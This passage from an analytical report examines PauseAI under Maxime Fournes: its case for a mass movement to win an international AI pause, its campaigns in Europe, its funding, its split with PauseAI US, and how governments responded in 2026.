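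According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. This somewhat supports Fournes's view that China is the more willing partner, although calling for coordination commits Xi to much less than a pause. That week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

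There is no sign that the march influenced the meeting. The two governments were already talking about AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) had reported their agreement on a permanent line of contact in September, well before the march. Joe Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Influence on French policy would be a fairer test of a French association. When PauseAI promoted Fournes, its announcement cited the group's growth, its press coverage and his media appearances, but no law, parliamentary vote or change in the government's position. PauseAI had every reason to mention his greatest successes in France, so it would probably have included any policy success from before December 2025. The march since then has shown that Pause IA can get a protest into the French press, but not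 that it has changed what the government does.

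## Leading PauseAI and the case for a mass movement

Fournes argues that protests can win press coverage and still leave policy unchanged because politicians hear from too few organised voters who care about the issue. He and a colleague, Matilda da Rui, made this argument at length in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (June 2026). They wrote it for readers who already worry about AI, six months after he took charge of PauseAI Global. It was also an appeal for money, so they had good reason to present PauseAI's record favourably.

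### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who receives an excellent briefing from ControlAI, a group that lobbies politicians about extinction risk. She more or less believes it but does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and set her against an industry that her own government is courting, and her constituents never write to her about AI. If many of them had been writing to her for six months, she would have enough political support to act on the same briefing.

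The case for a mass movement draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, specialists make the argument, and a thousand clumsy letters can matter even if none would persuade anyone, because they show that voters care. Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who lose clients if they lose money alone but not if everyone else loses money too. He thinks many politicians keep their fears about AI private to avoid a similar risk, and that a visible movement would make it safer to speak.

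Their real example is Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP who, they report, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. In their summary, they make the stronger claim that an MEP agreed but "could not act without public support". The difference matters because a politician can ask for public support to politely avoid promising anything. Even the stronger version would be only one legislator's explanation of her own inaction.

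Finally, Da Rui and Fournes expect a sudden shock to bring a surge of public involvement and briefly make a pause politically possible. They think only a movement that already exists could use such an opening, so they want to build one before most voters ask for a pause.

### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause requires five things, and they say PauseAI can help to supply three of them.

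| Condition | Who would mainly supply it |
|---|---|
| Public support visible enough to reward leaders who sign | PauseAI |
| Agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible position | Experts and policy organisations |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive | PauseAI |
| A technical and governance framework ready to use | Experts and policy organisations |
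| The capacity to turn a sudden event into political action | PauseAI |

PauseAI looks weakest on the condition about major powers. It had no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US has its own leadership. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* gave this as the main reason for not donating. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Volunteers from PauseAI Australia replied that their country could press both the United States and China because it has good relations with the former and trades heavily with the latter. Smaller countries could help in this way, but the decision would still rest with governments whose voters PauseAI barely reaches.

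### Amsterdam, Brussels and London

One way round this problem is to target the supply of chips. In December 2025 PauseAI protested in Amsterdam to urge the Dutch government and the Dutch company ASML to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a decision in the Netherlands could slow AI development elsewhere. But ASML sells to chipmakers rather than AI developers, so to cut off only the developers, the Dutch would have to control what chipmakers did with their products.

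In February 2026 PauseAI brought about eighty people from fifteen countries to Brussels for a weekend of training. It ended on the 23rd with a conference inside the European Parliament, hosted with the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář. PauseAI called a demonstration outside that afternoon to ask the EU to open negotiations on a treaty.

The main speaker at the conference was Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard university textbook on AI. According to PauseAI, he told MEPs that eight out of ten top AI researchers were convinced that AGI would lead to a loss of control. It is unclear whether he meant ten particular people or 80% of a larger group. Surveys of AI researchers in general show far less certainty.

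Eight of the European Parliament's 720 members attended the conference. Da Rui and Fournes say it led Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the AI Act through Parliament, to suggest extending the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under his suggestion, developers would face conditional restrictions once their models passed certain capability thresholds. This would address part of Fournes's complaint about the Act, but it was not a legislative proposal.

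PauseAI's London march that month drew 300 people, which da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest to date. The marchers went from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organised the march with groups that focus on AI's present harms. Da Rui and Fournes write that at an assembly afterwards, people who came because of those harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord".

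A marcher who attended the assembly disputed this in a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. People sat at tables of about eight, discussed their worries and then heard a combined list read out, and the marcher did not think anyone had changed their mind. The organisers had agreed beforehand that the march would demand a pause. The marcher also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. This is one attendee's recollection, but it is specific, and it undermines the post's best evidence that people worried about other harms come to support a pause.

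### What the national groups report

By June 2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about two hundred people were applying to volunteer each month. Twelve groups had taken part in its first coordinated campaign, before an AI summit in India. Da Rui and Fournes report that supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

They also give figures for France that PauseAI left out when it promoted Fournes. Pause IA had more than a hundred paying members, employed its own staff and had started ten local groups since December 2025. It had asked candidates in municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety and had held what they call the largest French-speaking conference on AI safety to date, possibly the one planned for the weekend before the Paris summit. The German group had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors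 to sign a call for limits on dangerous AI.

The British group came closest to changing a company's behavior. Sixty policymakers signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about broken safety commitments. Press coverage of the letter revealed that Google had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests that the letter played a part, but Google may have had other reasons.

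### Under $600,000 in three years

Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI did all this on less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. That figure leaves out much unpaid work. Fournes writes that he worked full-time for PauseAI without pay for two years, after about ten years in deep learning. He says here that he became convinced in 2023 that the race to superintelligence was the most urgent danger, which adds a third date to his account of his career change. He then took about six months to choose PauseAI, perhaps during the last part of the sabbatical year he described to Gresea.

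PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026. Da Rui and Fournes offered donors three options:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two training conferences a year |
| About $1 million | Organisers, a policy director, a fundraiser and new groups in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | More regional organisers, public affairs staff and paid advertising |

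Fournes said he was more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement within two years if it had ten times the resources. He did not say what size would count as large. The smallest budget on offer was 50% more than PauseAI had been spending each year.

The shortage had already affected the British group. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI Global could fund the group only until the end of June. In a reply to a reader, Fournes said PauseAI had just heard of a significant donation that should fund it for another two months, until about December. If the money ran out, he planned to return to a volunteer-run structure. PauseAI was still campaigning in September, but no later account of its finances was found.

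That summer Fournes also asked funders to move their money to work on policy, treaties and advocacy. The request appears in PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026), which is almost certainly his because it is written in the first person by someone who had been too busy "running PauseAI" to speak out much. He called empirical alignment research "a complete failure as a field" and told people to leave it immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the pause he described to Gresea, during which researchers would work on alignment, unless he meant that they should stop only until AI development is paused. The message was also risky for an organisation that relies on experts to persuade elites.

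### Whether governments need a push

A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, commented that PauseAI was well worth funding but doubted that politicians need organised voters before they act, citing the "Fable ban" as a counterexample. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then had to disable both models for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

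In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said Anthropic had not taken seriously enough a request to fix problems. No public campaign had asked for the ban.

Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without public pressure, but he argued that a lasting international pause needs it, because a pause would constrain both a powerful industry and governments that want to stay ahead. He added that one executive can undo overnight what another did overnight. The ban did prove fragile. Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

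The episode shows that a government can restrict an AI company quickly when officials want to. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because the order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Da Rui and Fournes mention a closer precedent, the international moratorium on human cloning, which governments reached without a strong body of voters behind it. They answer that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI. This is plausible, because human cloning never offered profits or military power on the same scale.

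### Drift and capture

A movement might also grow and then pursue something else. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that supporters judge a movement by its specific demands, so leaders who change those demands seem to betray their supporters, and the movement often splinters. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. But they say a movement needs a single clear demand, and the more firmly supporters commit to it, the harder it would be to replace.

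Outsiders could also capture the movement. A commenter relayed the worry that AI companies might form a sham regulator, win an exemption for "safety research" and use the movement's treaty to shut out competitors. Da Rui agreed that this danger was real and said a precise demand and a sound structure would reduce it. Since Fournes took over, PauseAI has replaced a leadership group of about twenty with a small paid team. National groups run their own campaigns but must follow a common charter, and PauseAI Global can withdraw their right to use the name.

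Those rules can stop a national group from changing the message, but they cannot control why people join. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. PauseAI has encouraged this to some extent with a campaign that uses fear of job loss to introduce the larger risks. But if it accepted only people who feared extinction, it might stay very small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can rally only a limited number of people.

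### Reach, and the French survey

The commenter from CeSIA also noted that the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, had attracted far more support for its statement on superintelligence than PauseAI had for a similar one. Fournes blamed PauseAI's lack of money, pointing out that the institute spent $17 million in 2024. That is about 28 times what PauseAI had spent in three years. He added that prominent scientists such as Bengio keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position.

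He also argued that collecting signatures and newsletter subscribers is shallower work than persuading people to take responsibility for an issue and bring in their friends. Research supports part of this. Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi, which Da Rui and Fournes cite, found that applicants' ties to other participants explained who went better than the strength of their beliefs did. But most of PauseAI's figures measure shallow participation. Its emailing tool lets a supporter contact a representative in under a minute. The hundred paying members in France are a much smaller group but better evidence of commitment.

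The commenter cited a CeSIA survey as evidence that French people agree with slowing or pausing AI, and wondered why they seemed not to want to associate with PauseAI. Fournes was more hopeful, concluding that the constituency already existed and needed only to be organised. Neither gave the survey's questions, sample or percentages, and the wording would matter because CeSIA itself campaigns on AI risk. People can also tell a pollster that AI should slow down without committing to anything. By Fournes's own account, such concern puts almost no pressure on politicians until somebody organises it, so the survey cannot show how many people would join or change their vote.

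### The break with PauseAI US

Da Rui and Fournes wrote only one sentence about PauseAI US. Dave Kasten, a critic of its director, Holly Elmore, replied that nobody could fairly assess PauseAI without knowing the two groups' shared history. He said Elmore had repeatedly made personal attacks on him and others who work on AI safety, and that both organisations had refused to oppose these attacks. Da Rui left it to Fournes, who was on leave, to respond.

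The names cause confusion. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore called her group the official PauseAI of the United States. *Best way to start a local group* is by someone who had already volunteered for PauseAI, applied to start an American chapter, and realised only later that the application had gone to PauseAI US.

Apparently in early September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that PauseAI no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. According to passages quoted in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, the chief executive told them to criticise people's actions and never their character, because personal attacks conflicted with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence.

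Elmore believes it is wrong to work for AI companies or defend them, and that there is no polite way to tell people so. Some of her defenders argued that harsh criticism makes milder criticism easier to voice. Other commenters disliked her methods but thought PauseAI's reasoning was poor, since people have to judge character when deciding whom to trust with a dangerous technology. One blamed funders for the email's cautious tone, claiming that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large backer of AI safety work, had refused to pay for advocacy.

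The email belatedly addressed Kasten's complaint about the attacks, but not his request for a history. It also left PauseAI without endorsed leaders in the country whose government matters most to its plan, just before public interest in AI risk surged.

### Crunch time in September

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not explained what people should do about it. Da Rui and Fournes had wanted a movement with a demand ready for such a moment.

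Fournes published "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything" about a week after the resignation. He thought the opening would last days rather than weeks, and asked people working in AI safety to spend it only on contacting journalists and politicians, joining protests and speaking out in public. He wanted Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to announce a summit on such a treaty. Britain was a sensible choice because it had hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Others made similar requests. WeMove Europe's August petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), called on the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause, and PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* urged Burnham's government to act.

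Burnham's first response was mild. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he told Parliament in September that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer.

On 30 November, just over two weeks after the date set for Pause IA's march in Paris, Burnham went much further. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027, and he wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". He proposed four guardrails:

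- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

This resembles Fournes's request in one important way, because Britain would convene other governments over the danger of losing control. The talks would include the two countries he most wants to bind, the United States and China, since both belong to the G20. But Burnham did not propose a pause. Developers could meet all four guardrails and keep building more powerful models, unless governments read the first as banning any system that nobody yet knew how to control. The evidence might support that strict reading. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's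 AI Security Institute found no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems.

There is also little sign that organised voters changed Burnham's mind. His office attributed the warning to his conversations with the institute and the leaders of AI companies, and cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had probably enabled. Fournes considers such channels at the top of government effective but hard to steer. Public alarm may still have made it easier for Burnham to speak, and a prime minister's office would be unlikely to credit protesters even if they had influenced him.

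Fournes could reply that PauseAI was too small and too poor to use the opening, as he had warned in June. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because he could credit a pause to organised voters and blame the lack of one on a shortage of money. Better evidence would be a record of how many constituents wrote to their MPs that autumn, and whether any MP changed position as a result.
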